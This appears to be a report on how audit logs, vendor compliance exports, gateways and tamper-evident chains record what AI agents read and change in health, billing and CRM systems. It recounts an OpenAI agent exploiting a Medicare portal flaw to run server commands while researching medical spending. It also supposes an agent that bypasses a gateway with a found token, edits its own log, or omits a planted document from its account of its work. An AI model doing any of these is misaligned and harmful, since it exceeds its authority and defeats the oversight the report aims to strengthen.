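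When an agent works through Dana's screen, the EHR system records the agent's activity as Dana's. The log may still show in detail what appeared on the screen, because EHR systems often log individual screens. That can include medications and diagnoses that the agent never needed but that loaded when it opened a chart.

The second route gives the best realistic answer today to the privacy officer's question in November. The EHR log would show that Dana's account, through the billing company's app, read the encounter of 22 September and perhaps its summary. The hospital can search that log without waiting for the company. It would then need the company's session trace to confirm that the billing assistant made the request, and that it did so for invoice 20881.

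### When one query returns 200 patients

Suppose Dana follows up by asking how many other patients the faulty rule affected. The agent requests all visits since 18 September:

```
GET /Encounter?date=ge2026-09-18&date=le2026-10-06&_count=50
```

The search matches visits by 200 patients. The EHR system could log one event with the search text, or one event for each patient.

A single event is compact and shows what the agent was trying to do, but the request contains no patient's name or number. If one of the 200 patients later asks who has seen their data, searching the log for their number finds nothing. Running the query again months later may not help, because staff correct dates, merge duplicate records and add late entries.

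In the IHE patterns, the query event records the search, and each event in the version for patient data names one patient. A server that fully applied the patient version would therefore write 200 events for this search.

The storage needed is too small to justify refusing. If thirty employees each ran one such search a day, the log would grow daily by 6,000 entries instead of 30, or 12 megabytes at two kilobytes per entry. Clutter is a more serious problem. If a nightly agent checks the accounts of all 40,000 patients, every patient's access history gains 365 lines a year, and a snooping employee's single read becomes harder to spot. The hospital can let reviewers filter out a known agent, but this works only if the agent has its own name in the log.

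The server should log what it returned, which may be less than what the search matched. The "_count=50" in the request limits each page to 50 visits. If each patient had one visit, the agent would need four pages to receive all 200 patients' visits. If it stopped after the first page, it would have seen 50 patients, and a log based on the matches would overstate the exposure by 150.

It is probably best to log one event for the search and a short event for each patient on any page the server sent, all linked by a request identifier or another shared reference. An investigator can then start from either the patient or the query. Dana's agent could also have avoided much of the exposure. FHIR lets a program request only the number of matches, so if a rough count of visits had been enough, the server would not have had to return any patient's data.

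Exports make the same problem larger. In many EHR systems, a back-end program can request data on a group of patients, and the system then prepares the files and provides download links. The log entry for the request shows which group the program asked for. To establish which patients were affected, the hospital also needs records of who was in the group at that moment and which files the program downloaded.

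### How well EHR logs match what people did

Researchers have used EHR logs for years to study how doctors spend their time, which gives some independent evidence of the logs' quality. *Using electronic health record audit logs to study clinical activity* (Rule, Chiang and Hribar, 2020) reviewed 85 articles. Only 19 of them validated their results, nine by directly observing people at work. The accuracy varied. Researchers also made different choices about which entries to discard and how to treat gaps in activity, so two teams could calculate different workdays from the same log.

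*Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU Using Audit-Logs and Screen Recordings* (Sinha, Stevens and colleagues, 2021) compared EHR time calculated from the audit log with time observed in screen recordings of staff in a 36-bed children's intensive care unit at Stanford. The two measures had a correlation of 0.98. Each minute in the log corresponded to 0.95 minutes of observed time in the system, but only 0.75 minutes of active use.

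This is good evidence that a log can measure how long someone had the EHR system open, but much weaker evidence that it is adequate for a privacy investigation. Total time can match almost perfectly even if the log misses a document someone opened for ten seconds, which may be the one the privacy officer is asking about. The gap between 0.95 and 0.75 also shows that an open chart does not prove anyone was reading it.

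The results may not carry over to agents either. The staff in the study used the EHR system's screens, while most agents use an API, and the system may log the two with different software. An agent can also open fifty documents in the time a nurse takes to open one.

Agents are easier to study than people in one respect, because the application running an agent can record every request the agent sends and every result it receives. Researchers therefore don't have to watch hours of video. A hospital could have an agent open 100 known documents belonging to test patients, then count how many appear in the EHR log and how many of those entries identify the right document and user. This would test whether the log records individual reads correctly, which the time comparison could not do.

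### The Australian Medicare portal

A 2026 case shows how long an agent's access to a health system can go unnoticed when the agent doesn't use an account. The agent accessed the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which is not an EHR system but a public website with figures on Australian health spending. It belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare insurance programme.

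Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal's public reporting page that let it run commands on the server without logging in.

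| Date (2026, Australian time) | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent breached the portal at around 4–5 am |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia noticed the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
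| 15 September | Its security team confirmed the vulnerability |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read portions of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server and read it back. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* gives a narrower version of OpenAI's account, in which access was limited to aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The email is the better guide to what the agent opened because it also mentions program files and settings. Australian officials agreed that there was no evidence of access to patient data, while their forensic investigation continued.

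Services Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and only because OpenAI told the agency. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The public accounts do not show whether the portal logged the requests and nobody noticed them, or never recorded them in a useful form.

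HIPAA's requirement for a unique user name would not have identified this agent, because it never logged in. A server log could still have recorded unusual instructions arriving through the public interface and a new file appearing on the machine. An investigator would probably have needed a network address or OpenAI's own records to connect them to OpenAI. OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions, but the company found the incident almost two months later, only when it reviewed what Information Age describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

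## Customer and financial records

After reading the chart, Dana's agent moved to the billing system, where it read account 7730 at 10:09 and reduced invoice 20881 from \$412 to \$236 at 10:11. Accounting software keeps good records of changes like this one but often records little about reads.

A change history shows who altered a record, when, and usually the old and new values, while a read log shows who opened it. Accounting vendors put most of their effort into change history because financial control depends on it, and reading a record doesn't alter the financial statements. Sage Intacct's *Audit Trail* explains that everything in that product can affect a company's financial statements, so people inside and outside the company need to know what changed and who changed it.

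### Changes and reads in NetSuite

NetSuite, Oracle's accounting and business management system, writes a "system note" for each change to a record. According to Oracle's *System Notes Terminology*, the note contains the date, the user, the user's role, the type of change, and the old and new values. No user, script or application can edit the note. Oracle's *Auditing Primary Data and Configuration Changes in NetSuite* describes a Context field that records how the change was made, such as through the ordinary screens, a script or web services.

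The note on the invoice would therefore contain Dana's name and both amounts, but it might not show that an AI agent made the correction. A member of the user forum NetSuite Professionals reports that changes made through MCP have no context of their own. Another member suggests giving agents a dedicated role, which the note would include. A forum thread is weak evidence, but a company can check this with a single test edit.

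Reads create no system notes. Oracle's *Auditing Data Changes using Searches* explains that this is because running a saved search does not change data. Each saved search has a log of who ran or exported it in the past 60 days, but an agent that writes a new query for each task may never use a saved search.

Agents connect to NetSuite through its MCP server, the AI Connector Service. Oracle's *Connect to the NetSuite AI Connector Service* lists the contents of the log for these calls:

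- the time, duration and status of the request;
- the user's email address;
- the HTTP status code, the method and the URL path.

The list includes no customer, invoice or query. The path probably adds little, because a client sends all its calls to one server address. The read at 10:09 and the correction at 10:11 could then look almost the same, as two successful requests by Dana. NetSuite also keeps this log for only 21 days in live systems, so both entries would have expired on 27 October.

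Each connected application has a separate log. Since 4 March 2026, every new ChatGPT connection has needed its own integration record in NetSuite, so an investigator may have to check several logs.

### Sage Intacct's paid read log

Sage Intacct, another accounting system, sells read logging as a subscription, mainly to customers that must comply with HIPAA. Its *Advanced Audit Trail overview* says the subscription tracks access to customer, vendor and contact records, including through API queries. If Dana's company stores each patient's billing account as a customer record, the log should include the read at 10:09.

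The log identifies the record but not the field, so the privacy officer could not tell whether the agent saw a patient's date of birth or only a phone number. It also counts a record as accessed when the record only appears in a list. To reduce these false positives, Sage Intacct shows subscribers only ten records at a time in many lists and cuts the default size of one common API query from 100 records to 10. At that default, an agent must make 20 requests to retrieve 200 customer records.

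Sage Intacct does not log reads of attachments, custom fields or employee records, and it tells HIPAA customers not to keep health information in custom fields or employee records. A billing agent might well open a scanned medical bill attached to an invoice, and the log would not show it.

Reading the log also adds to it. If a report shows 2,000 accesses, viewing it creates 2,000 more entries, so a second report run immediately afterwards shows 4,000 unless the investigator filters out the new ones.

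### Which Salesforce logs show reads

Salesforce holds companies' customer records, including sales and support cases. Salesforce's *An Architect's Guide to Event Monitoring* describes the logs in its standard editions. The setup audit trail lists administrators' changes to settings over the past six months. Field history lists changes to individual records and is kept for a limited time unless the customer pays for longer storage. Neither log shows who read a record.

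For that, a company needs Event Monitoring, which delivers event data in several forms.

| Event data | What it covers | Delay | Normal retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free log files | Seven event types, including logins and total API usage | Next day | One day |
| Paid log files | Over 70 types, including report exports and API calls | 3–6 hours or more for hourly files; next day for daily files | One year |
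| Event log objects (paid) | 43 types, in a form that administrators can query | 25–45 minutes | 30 days |
| Real-time events (paid) | About 20 types, including API queries, reports and list views | Almost none | Six months for most, if an administrator turns on storage |

Salesforce sells Event Monitoring on its own or as part of Shield, a security package. Salesforce's *Learn the Core Concepts of Event Monitoring* says that event log objects and real-time events need further licences, and refers customers to their account team. It also lists a 30-day maximum for stored history, while Salesforce's developer documentation lists a year for log files. A company should check its own setting before relying on either figure.

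Even the paid files can be incomplete. Salesforce's *Using Event Monitoring* says they "aren't a system of record for user activity", because an outage or a move between servers can leave gaps. Salesforce's *EventLogFile* adds that when a program bundles several API requests into one, the log files contain only the outer request. An agent that bundles its reads to save time would leave less evidence than one that sends them separately.

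### What a logged query contains

Programs request Salesforce data in SOQL, a query language similar to the SQL used for databases. Suppose Dana's company keeps its invoices in Salesforce, and on 7 October she asks the agent which invoices patients have disputed. The real-time event for an API query is called ApiEvent. A shortened one, with invented values, might look like this:

```json
{
  "EventDate": "2026-10-07T09:30:05.000Z",
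  "Username": "dana@medbill.example",
  "Operation": "Query",
  "QueriedEntities": "Invoice__c",
  "Query": "SELECT Id, Amount__c FROM Invoice__c WHERE Status__c = 'Disputed'",
  "RowsProcessed": 12,
  "ConnectedAppId": null,
  "AdditionalInfo": { "task": "a03e" }
}
```

The query text shows an investigator that the agent asked for the ID and amount of every disputed invoice, but not for patients' names. The row count shows that twelve invoices matched, but the query text doesn't show which ones.

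ApiEvent can fill that gap. Salesforce's *ApiEvent* also describes a Records field, which can contain the ID of each record returned. Together with the query text, those IDs show which fields of which invoices the agent received, which is more exact than Sage Intacct's log. The page's introduction mentions only two older kinds of API, but its field descriptions also cover the REST API that many connectors use, so a company should run a test query to check whether the IDs appear.

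Another log of the same query may lack these details. Salesforce's *UniqueQueryEventLog* lists the query text and identifiers for an agent and its session, but no username, row count or record IDs. An investigator would have to look up this entry's user session key in another log to identify Dana.

The empty "ConnectedAppId" in the example is also a problem. Salesforce fills this field when a call triggers an OAuth login, and leaves it empty if the user already has an active token. If the agent logs in once and then runs forty queries, most of the entries may not identify the app. The investigator can trace them back to the login through a key that all events in one login session share.

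The connector can supply the missing task number. Salesforce stores up to 30 custom values that a program sends in the headers of a request, such as "task" in the example. Sending the task number this way would take a small change to the connector and would link each query to a session trace. Salesforce does not verify the value, so it is only as reliable as the connector.

### Reconstructing the rows

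When a log contains the query but no record IDs, running the query again may not show which records the agent read, because the data may have changed. Suppose the company reruns the query on 20 November. Since October, staff have settled nine of the twelve disputes, and patients have disputed nine other invoices. The query returns twelve rows again, which seems to confirm the result, but only three are invoices that the agent saw.

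An agent's ordinary work can also make the evidence unreliable within minutes. If it reads the disputed invoices and marks one as settled, later searches for disputed invoices will not return that one.

A more careful reconstruction starts with a backup from before 7 October. The company applies the changes in its field history up to 09:30, then runs the query with the permissions Dana had at that moment. This works only if Salesforce was tracking the status field and the company still has any deleted invoices. If the query contains a relative date such as "the last 30 days", the investigator must replace it with the actual dates. A matching row count supports the result but doesn't prove it.

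All this could take more work than storing twelve IDs at the time would have, and the same is true of the EHR query over 200 patients.

### How Salesforce marks agents

According to Salesforce's *Security Best Practices*, every tool call through the MCP servers Salesforce runs has the permissions of the user who authorised the connection, and the logs attribute it to that user. These servers do not accept service accounts. Salesforce also labels the traffic "SALESFORCE_HOSTED_MCP", so an investigator can separate the agent's calls from the user's own on-screen work.

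That category is in the API Total Usage log, one of the seven free event types. The log also has categories for Salesforce's own Agentforce agents and for external applications. An older version of Salesforce's documentation also lists the object type and the connected app. A company without the paid add-on could build a basic history by downloading this log every day before it expires.

If the billing assistant used the ordinary API instead of MCP, its requests would probably fall under "external application", the same category as a conventional program that copies contacts every night. Only the app's name or a value added by the connector would show that the caller was an AI agent.

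For Agentforce agents, Salesforce also keeps a session trace with the user's input and the agent's planning decisions, actions, errors and final output. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* says customers no longer pay extra data charges for this trace. UniqueQuery entries have fields for the agent and its session, so an investigator may be able to connect a query to the conversation it came from.

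According to the same announcement, citations will highlight the passage an answer came from. This will help reviewers check answers, but citations are not a reliable list of what an agent read, as Korman's tests of Microsoft Copilot showed.

Exporting the traces is slow for now. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* limits each request to one session, which must have started in the previous 72 hours. A company that wants traces in its own storage should collect them at least every two days.

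### The Salesloft Drift theft

Attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, a chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, and used them to copy customers' data. In August 2025, many companies had to work out from Salesforce logs what the attackers had read through Drift's connection. Humans chose what to read, rather than an AI agent, but the case shows what an integration's access looks like in the logs.

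According to Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attackers exported data from at least 8 to 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to cloud services. Google tracks the attackers as UNC6395. It told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known access.

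The attackers first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in a company's system. Google also published two of the queries that retrieved data, which show that the text of a query can leave much unclear about what it retrieved.

One query requested 20 fields, including email addresses and phone numbers, for the 20 active users who had logged in most recently. The query text shows exactly which fields were requested, but the list of users changes as people log in. A company that reran the query a day later could easily have warned the wrong employees.

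The other query requested up to 10,000 support cases, with no filter or sort order. If a company had 8,000 cases, the attackers could have received all of them. A company with 25,000 could not tell from the query which cases the attackers received, so it would need the record IDs or have to treat every case as exposed.

The attackers deleted their query jobs, but Larsen and colleagues report that this did not affect the logs. Google advised companies to check several sources:

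- Event Monitoring logs for the user account behind the Drift connection;
- login activity from the Drift app;
- UniqueQuery events, for the text of the queries;
- Salesforce's support team, for the specific queries the attackers ran.

Support was presumably the most important source for companies that had not bought Event Monitoring.

Because the tokens were genuine, the account and app in the logs could look like normal Drift activity. The better clues were the queries, the network addresses and the name the attackers' software sent, which in some cases was "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher/1.0". An attacker can easily change that name. Unusual queries would stand out less if the stolen token belonged to an agent that writes new queries for every task, because the company would have no fixed pattern to compare them with.

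Salesforce's logs could not show the full extent of the theft either. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

### Duties to keep these logs

The strictest general rule on reads covers payment cards. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, requires companies to log all individual user access to cardholder data (Requirement 10). Each entry must identify the user and the affected data, among other details. Companies must keep these logs for a year, with the latest three months ready for immediate analysis, so they would need to regularly export a log that expires after 21 days. The rule would cover the read of account 7730 if the account contains the patient's card number. Many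 companies leave card numbers with a payment processor, partly to avoid these duties.

Rules on financial reporting mainly concern changes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the management of a US public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. One control might require a supervisor to approve any invoice reduction above \$100. If Dana's agent reduces the invoice with her token and another agent approves it with the supervisor's token, the change history will show two people. An auditor could conclude that both people had reviewed the \$176 reduction when neither had.

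FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI, *GenAI* (FINRA, 2025), to its annual oversight report for 2026. FINRA warns that agents' complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace and complicate audits. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor which systems an agent accesses and how it handles data, and how to track its actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording the model version used.

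FINRA presents these as considerations and does not specify which fields a log entry should contain. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a later FINRA post, Ruppert describes the agents that firms are beginning to explore, including some that execute trades, and states that the post creates no new requirements. Existing duties to supervise staff and keep records still apply when a firm uses an agent. A firm that cannot show which customer accounts an agent read may struggle to show that it supervised the agent properly.

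### The account read and the corrected invoice

What Dana's company can prove about 10:09 and 10:11 depends heavily on its billing system. The table assumes that the agent used her authority.

| Billing system | Read of account 7730 | Correction of invoice 20881 | Available on 20 November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetSuite, through MCP | A request by Dana, with no account in the documented fields | Dana, her role and both amounts | The correction only |
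| Sage Intacct with Advanced Audit Trail | Dana and the customer record | Dana and the change | Probably both |
| Salesforce with stored API events | Dana, the query and probably the record's ID | Dana and both amounts, if field history covers them | The read until 6 April 2027; the correction if field history still has it |
| Salesforce without the add-on | An API request and the type of object | Dana and both amounts, if field history covers them | The correction, if field history still has it; the read only if the company downloaded the log in time |

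With NetSuite, the company could not show from the documented logs that the agent had opened account 7730 and no other patient's account.

A change history also shows the new amount but not the reason for it. The agent could write the task number and a short explanation in the invoice's memo field when it makes the correction. Anyone who later questions the \$236 would then know which session trace to request.

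## Logs kept by the agent, its vendor and the network

That session trace is one of four records outside the SaaS systems that could show what the agent read. Whether anyone can still produce it in November depends on who runs the agent and what they chose to keep.

| Source | What it can record | Who controls it | What never reaches it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent vendor's compliance export | Prompts, replies, tool calls and results | The vendor | Sessions in excluded products; data the agent never sends to the model |
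| The session trace | Each step the agent's application takes | Whoever runs the agent | The work of separate programs that the agent starts |
| A gateway | Calls that pass through it | The company's IT staff | Direct API calls, local commands, agents built into SaaS products |
| The device | Commands, file access, network connections | Whoever administers the machine | Agents that run in a vendor's cloud |

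### What agent vendors let customers export

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers one such export, and its *Compliance API* describes the main parts. An activity feed lists events such as logins and new chats. Session transcripts matter more here because they include tool calls and their results.

Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* lists the products covered, including Cowork (an agent for office work), Claude Code (an agent for programming), the Claude add-ins for Microsoft and Google documents, and the chat in Claude's Chrome extension. If Dana had used Cowork, the transcript for 10:08 would include the names of the connector and the tool, the patient's number, the date and the text of the visit summary. The export cuts each piece of text in a tool result to 10,000 bytes by default, but an investigator who needs more of a long chart can request up to about one megabyte.

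For sessions on employees' machines, Anthropic assembles the transcript from the requests that reach its servers and installs nothing on the machine. If the agent runs a program that searches all 1,200 files in billing-rules and prints one matching line, the transcript contains the command and that line.

Connector results can go missing in the same way. Claude Science, an app for researchers, calls connectors from code it writes, and the transcript includes a connector's results only if the code prints them. If the code fetched the encounters of 200 patients and printed only the number of patients, an investigator would find the request in the transcript but no patient's name.

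Anthropic also leaves some sessions out completely:

- Claude Code sessions in which the programmer signs in with a developer key, or uses Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.
- Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud.
- Local sessions under an agreement that Anthropic retains no data.
- Local sessions in products other than Cowork and Claude Code, for customers with Anthropic's "HIPAA readiness" setting.

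That setting also shortens the time Anthropic keeps these customers' local transcripts, from the usual six years to 30 days at most. Dana's company would probably be one of these customers, so a Cowork transcript from 6 October would expire by 5 November. This limits how long a second copy of the chart stays with Anthropic, but a company that wants the evidence has to export it before it expires. Turning on the export after an incident won't recover earlier local sessions, because Anthropic captures them only while the Compliance API is on.

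OpenAI's *Compliance API documentation* describes a similar export for ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans. OpenAI keeps these logs for 30 days and tells customers who need them longer to download them continuously. According to Elastic, whose search software can import the logs, they include requests to connected apps and the responses, tool calls by Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), and connector calls by agents that a company sets up in ChatGPT.

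As with Claude Code, whether a Codex session appears in the export depends on how the employee signs in. *Codex Enterprise Analytics and Compliance APIs* (Vaughan, 2026) says the export covers Codex when the employee signs in through ChatGPT, but not with an API key. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor, says the export also omits applications that a company's developers build on OpenAI's API.

Anthropic's transcripts also come only from its Enterprise products. If Dana's company itself built the billing assistant on either vendor's developer API, neither export would contain the session, and the company's own trace would be the only full record.

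### Claude Tag

Claude Tag is an Anthropic agent that employees can call on in Slack channels. It is in public beta and normally works in other systems under service accounts that the customer creates for it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* sent administrators to four places:

1. An audit page, which lists scheduled work and, on request, network events.
2. Memory files, which contain what Claude has saved about a channel or workspace.
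3. The attribution on each action. A pull request, for example, names the Claude app and links to the Slack thread it came from.
4. The audit log of each connected service.

According to the page, there was "no per-action log of every task and who asked". The network export could not replace such a log because it left out Git and MCP traffic. If Claude Tag had done Dana's task using MCP for Slack, the EHR system and billing, and Git for the repository, the export would have contained at most the request that opened the pull request.

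By December, Anthropic had added a fifth source, session transcripts, for Enterprise customers with the Compliance API. There was still no per-action log, but the transcripts contain tool calls and their results, which provide much of the same information. Anthropic now called the network export "best effort" and warned that Claude may have made requests that it doesn't list. A company should test whether its export includes Git and MCP traffic.

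That warning is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, which says the company records every network call made with agent credentials. The documentation is safer to rely on. It has also become more careful about connected services. In July it said that a service's audit log shows "everything Claude did there", but in December it said only that the log shows Claude's actions. The logs of GitHub, Slack and NetSuite show that a service may not record reads.

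When someone mentions Claude Tag in a channel, the session belongs to the agent, and the field for the person who started it may be empty. Searching the transcripts by Dana's user ID would not find Dana's session, because that search leaves out all sessions that belong to an agent. The investigator would have to list every Claude Tag session from that morning and check who sent each message, where Anthropic could identify the sender.

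The name in the EHR log would also depend on whether Dana asked in a channel or a direct message. In a channel, Claude Tag uses its service account unless the task needs an employee's personal connectors. In a direct message, it uses the employee's own account and credentials.

Anthropic deletes a channel's transcripts when someone deletes the channel in Slack or removes it from Claude Tag. An administrator removing old channels in late October could erase the evidence by accident.

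### Traces and OpenTelemetry

A company that runs its own agent can record the session itself. Many do this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does and sending the records to a collector. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation with a start time, a duration, some attributes and a reference to the operation that started it. Part of the trace of Dana's task might look like this, in simplified form:

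```
task 9f2c                          started 10:02:03
  model call                       2.1 s
  tool call  slack.search          0.6 s   ok
  ...
  model call                       3.4 s
  tool call  ehr.get_encounter     0.4 s   ok
    arguments (optional)           patient 4471, 2026-09-22
    result (optional)              text of the visit summary
```

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these details standard names, such as "gen_ai.tool.name", so that different products can read each other's traces. The conventions make recording arguments and results optional, because both may contain sensitive data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident agent logs, describes the mainstream tracing platforms as tools for debugging and monitoring. Names and durations are enough for an engineer who wants to know why a task took twelve minutes, but the privacy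 officer also needs the arguments, which identify the patient.

Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that Cowork can send an event for each tool call to the customer's collector, with a shared number linking all events that follow from one prompt. Cowork also records whether a person approved the action. Current desktop versions leave out prompts, replies, tool inputs, and the names of MCP servers and tools unless an administrator turns them on. Sessions that start on the web or in the mobile app never include this content. A company could therefore collect Cowork events without being able to tell which systems the agent read.

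Even without that content, Cowork always sends some sensitive data, including users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and API error messages, which can repeat part of the request that caused the error.

A trace can also stop where the agent hands work to another program. Anthropic says Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the shell commands and MCP servers it starts, so those programs send no records of their own unless someone configures them separately. A code repository can also contain a setting that turns off Claude Code's telemetry. The company using Claude Code can prevent this by locking the setting centrally.

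### One call through a gateway

A gateway gives the company a record that doesn't depend on the agent's application. Here is how the read at 10:08 could pass through one:

1. The agent's MCP client sends the call to the gateway. The call contains the tool's name, the patient's number and the date.
2. The gateway checks the client's credential, which identifies the billing assistant and perhaps Dana.
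3. It compares the call with the company's rules, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide.
4. It logs the time, the agent, the tool, the arguments and the decision.
5. It forwards an allowed call to the EHR vendor's MCP server, if necessary with a credential that the agent never holds.
6. It logs the outcome and returns the visit summary to the agent.

Surapani and colleagues favour checking each call at this point over trusting one broad credential from the start. This helps investigators because the log can also include refused calls, which may never reach the SaaS vendor.

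Real gateways record less than they could. Aembit's *Supported protocols and application fields* says the product removes the query string (the part of a web address after the question mark) to avoid logging sensitive values. For the search that returned 200 patients' visits, such a log would contain "/Encounter" but not the dates. Infisical's similar proxy uses its "debug" level to log requests that merely pass through, and operators often leave that level off. MCPProxy's *Activity Log* lists blocked calls, configuration changes, and each start and stop of the proxy. The start and stop records would help an investigator who finds a gap in the log.

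A gateway logs only the requests that pass through it. Suppose the agent finds an EHR token on Dana's laptop and writes a short script that calls the EHR vendor's API directly. The EHR system may log the read, but the gateway won't. The gateway also has no record of local commands, such as a text search through the cloned repository, because they make no network request. The same is true of reads by agents built into a SaaS product, such as Slackbot, which happen on the vendor's servers.

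The company can close the direct route by keeping the EHR credential only in the gateway, so a script without the credential fails. It can also block other outbound traffic. Anthropic says Claude Tag does both. Neither method affects local commands.

The company must also decide whether calls can continue when the gateway's log is unavailable. Allowing them would leave some unrecorded, but blocking them would stop Dana's work. *Mandato* (2026), a proposed design for a gateway that enforces signed permissions, would block them. Its evaluation plan includes restarting the proxy and interrupting the service that makes decisions, then counting any call without a log record as a defect. The plan gives targets but no results.

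### The Aegis measurement

Checking every call adds delay, which is a common objection to doing it. Nian and colleagues measured the delay from Aegis, a layer that intercepts tool calls before they run. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. This includes the time to extract the text from the call, make a round trip over HTTP, classify the risk and check the rules. It doesn't include the time a person takes to decide on a held call, which could be minutes.

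Nian and colleagues say a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. At the median delay, Dana's eight accesses would take less than a tenth of a second longer in total, which she would not notice. The group built Aegis and concedes that independent replication would strengthen its case. But the true delay would have to be a hundred times the reported one to matter much for a task like hers.

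Wrong decisions could cause more trouble than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If thirty employees each gave the agent twenty tasks a day, with eight calls per task, Aegis would raise about 58 false alarms daily at that rate. A gateway that only records calls would avoid them.

### Records from the device

Local commands leave evidence on the machine where they run. Several security products can already find which computers have an AI agent installed. Elastic points out that such detection shows which machines have Cursor, a code editor with an agent, but not what Cursor does there.

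Cursor and Claude Code therefore offer hooks, which run a program of the company's choice at set moments, including at the start of a session, before a shell command, after a file edit, and on each MCP call. The program receives a description of the event, which it can store, and for some events it can stop the action. Elastic's list includes edits but not reads, so a company should check that its agent has a hook for reading files. A hook before a shell command could record that the agent ran "python check_rules.py", but not which files the script opened.

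The operating system can record an agent's requests to open files and network connections, because its core, the kernel, handles every such request. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) presents a system that logs these requests by AI agents on supercomputers and keeps them in a tamper-evident record. The system shares the name AEGIS with a different one that Nian and colleagues measured. The test machine had 256 processor cores and ran Linux, so the results are weak evidence of how the system would work on an office laptop.

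A kernel log could show that the agent opened "visit_length.py" in its copy of billing-rules, which GitHub can't show. It would be less useful for the file of test patients that a programmer deleted in 2023, because Git usually packs old versions together in large compressed files. The log would show that Git opened a pack, but not which old file it took out. A hook that recorded the Git command could identify the file. For the chart read at 10:08, the kernel log would contain the time and address of the connection, but encryption would hide the patient's number.

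Device records also can't cover an agent that runs elsewhere, and someone who administers their own machine may be able to turn them off. Speakeasy's *Organization settings / OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that Codex tasks in OpenAI's cloud send no telemetry from a device, so the customer has to rely on OpenAI's export.

### Making changes to a log detectable

The hospital has little reason to trust the company's log if the company could have edited it before handing it over. Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 means anyone with access can change entries unnoticed.

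At level 1, the log is append-only, so the system accepts new entries but doesn't allow deletions or reordering. OpenAI describes its compliance logs as append-only and immutable. The customer still has to trust whoever runs the storage.

Level 2 adds a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text produces a different code. Each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

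```
code 1 = hash(10:06 clone billing-rules)
code 2 = hash(code 1 + 10:08 read encounter 4471/2026-09-22)
code 3 = hash(code 2 + 10:09 read account 7730)
```

If someone changes 4471 to 4417 in the second entry, code 2 and every later code will no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could change the entry and recalculate those codes. They could also delete the last few entries, and the remaining codes would still match.

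To prevent this, the company can regularly give the latest code to someone outside its control. *Agent Flight Recorder* extends an existing pattern in which a system keeps a hash chain locally and periodically records a code on a blockchain. A billing company could more simply send the latest code to the hospital every hour. The hospital could then detect any later change to the entries that code covers, but not changes to entries added since the last code was sent.

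At level 3 the system signs entries or batches of entries with a private key, so an outsider can check which key signed them. Aegis does this and also uses a hash chain. The signatures are only as reliable as the protection of the key. If the key is on Dana's laptop and the agent can use it, the agent can sign false entries.

None of these methods proves that the log is complete. If the agent bypassed the gateway for a read at 10:08, the chain would run from the clone at 10:06 to the account read at 10:09, and every code and signature would be correct. The company could detect the missing read only by comparing the gateway's log with another record, such as the hospital's.

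Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed had any such protection. According to *Agent Flight Recorder*, Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

### The agent's own account of its work

When the agent finished, it gave Dana a short explanation. The privacy officer may not be able to rely on that explanation, or on a list requested from the agent, as a record of what it read.

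The model's explanation is weaker evidence than a gateway log, even if every sentence in it is true. The model wrote it to explain the invoice, so it could easily omit the private message about another patient that the Slack search returned. In a long session, the application may also have replaced earlier steps with a summary before the model wrote its explanation. An attacker who planted instructions in a document could also tell the model not to mention that document. The gateway writes its log entry from the call itself, and the model's later output doesn't change that entry.

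Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its transcripts. An application sometimes sends earlier replies back as part of the conversation's history. If Anthropic can't match such a reply to one it captured, it marks the reply as "client_asserted", meaning nobody has verified who wrote it.

A log loses this advantage if the agent can write to it. An agent that runs commands under Dana's account can usually change any file that she can, including a log in her folder. The company should immediately send each entry to another machine, through an account that can add entries but not change or delete them.

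### The privacy cost of a full trace

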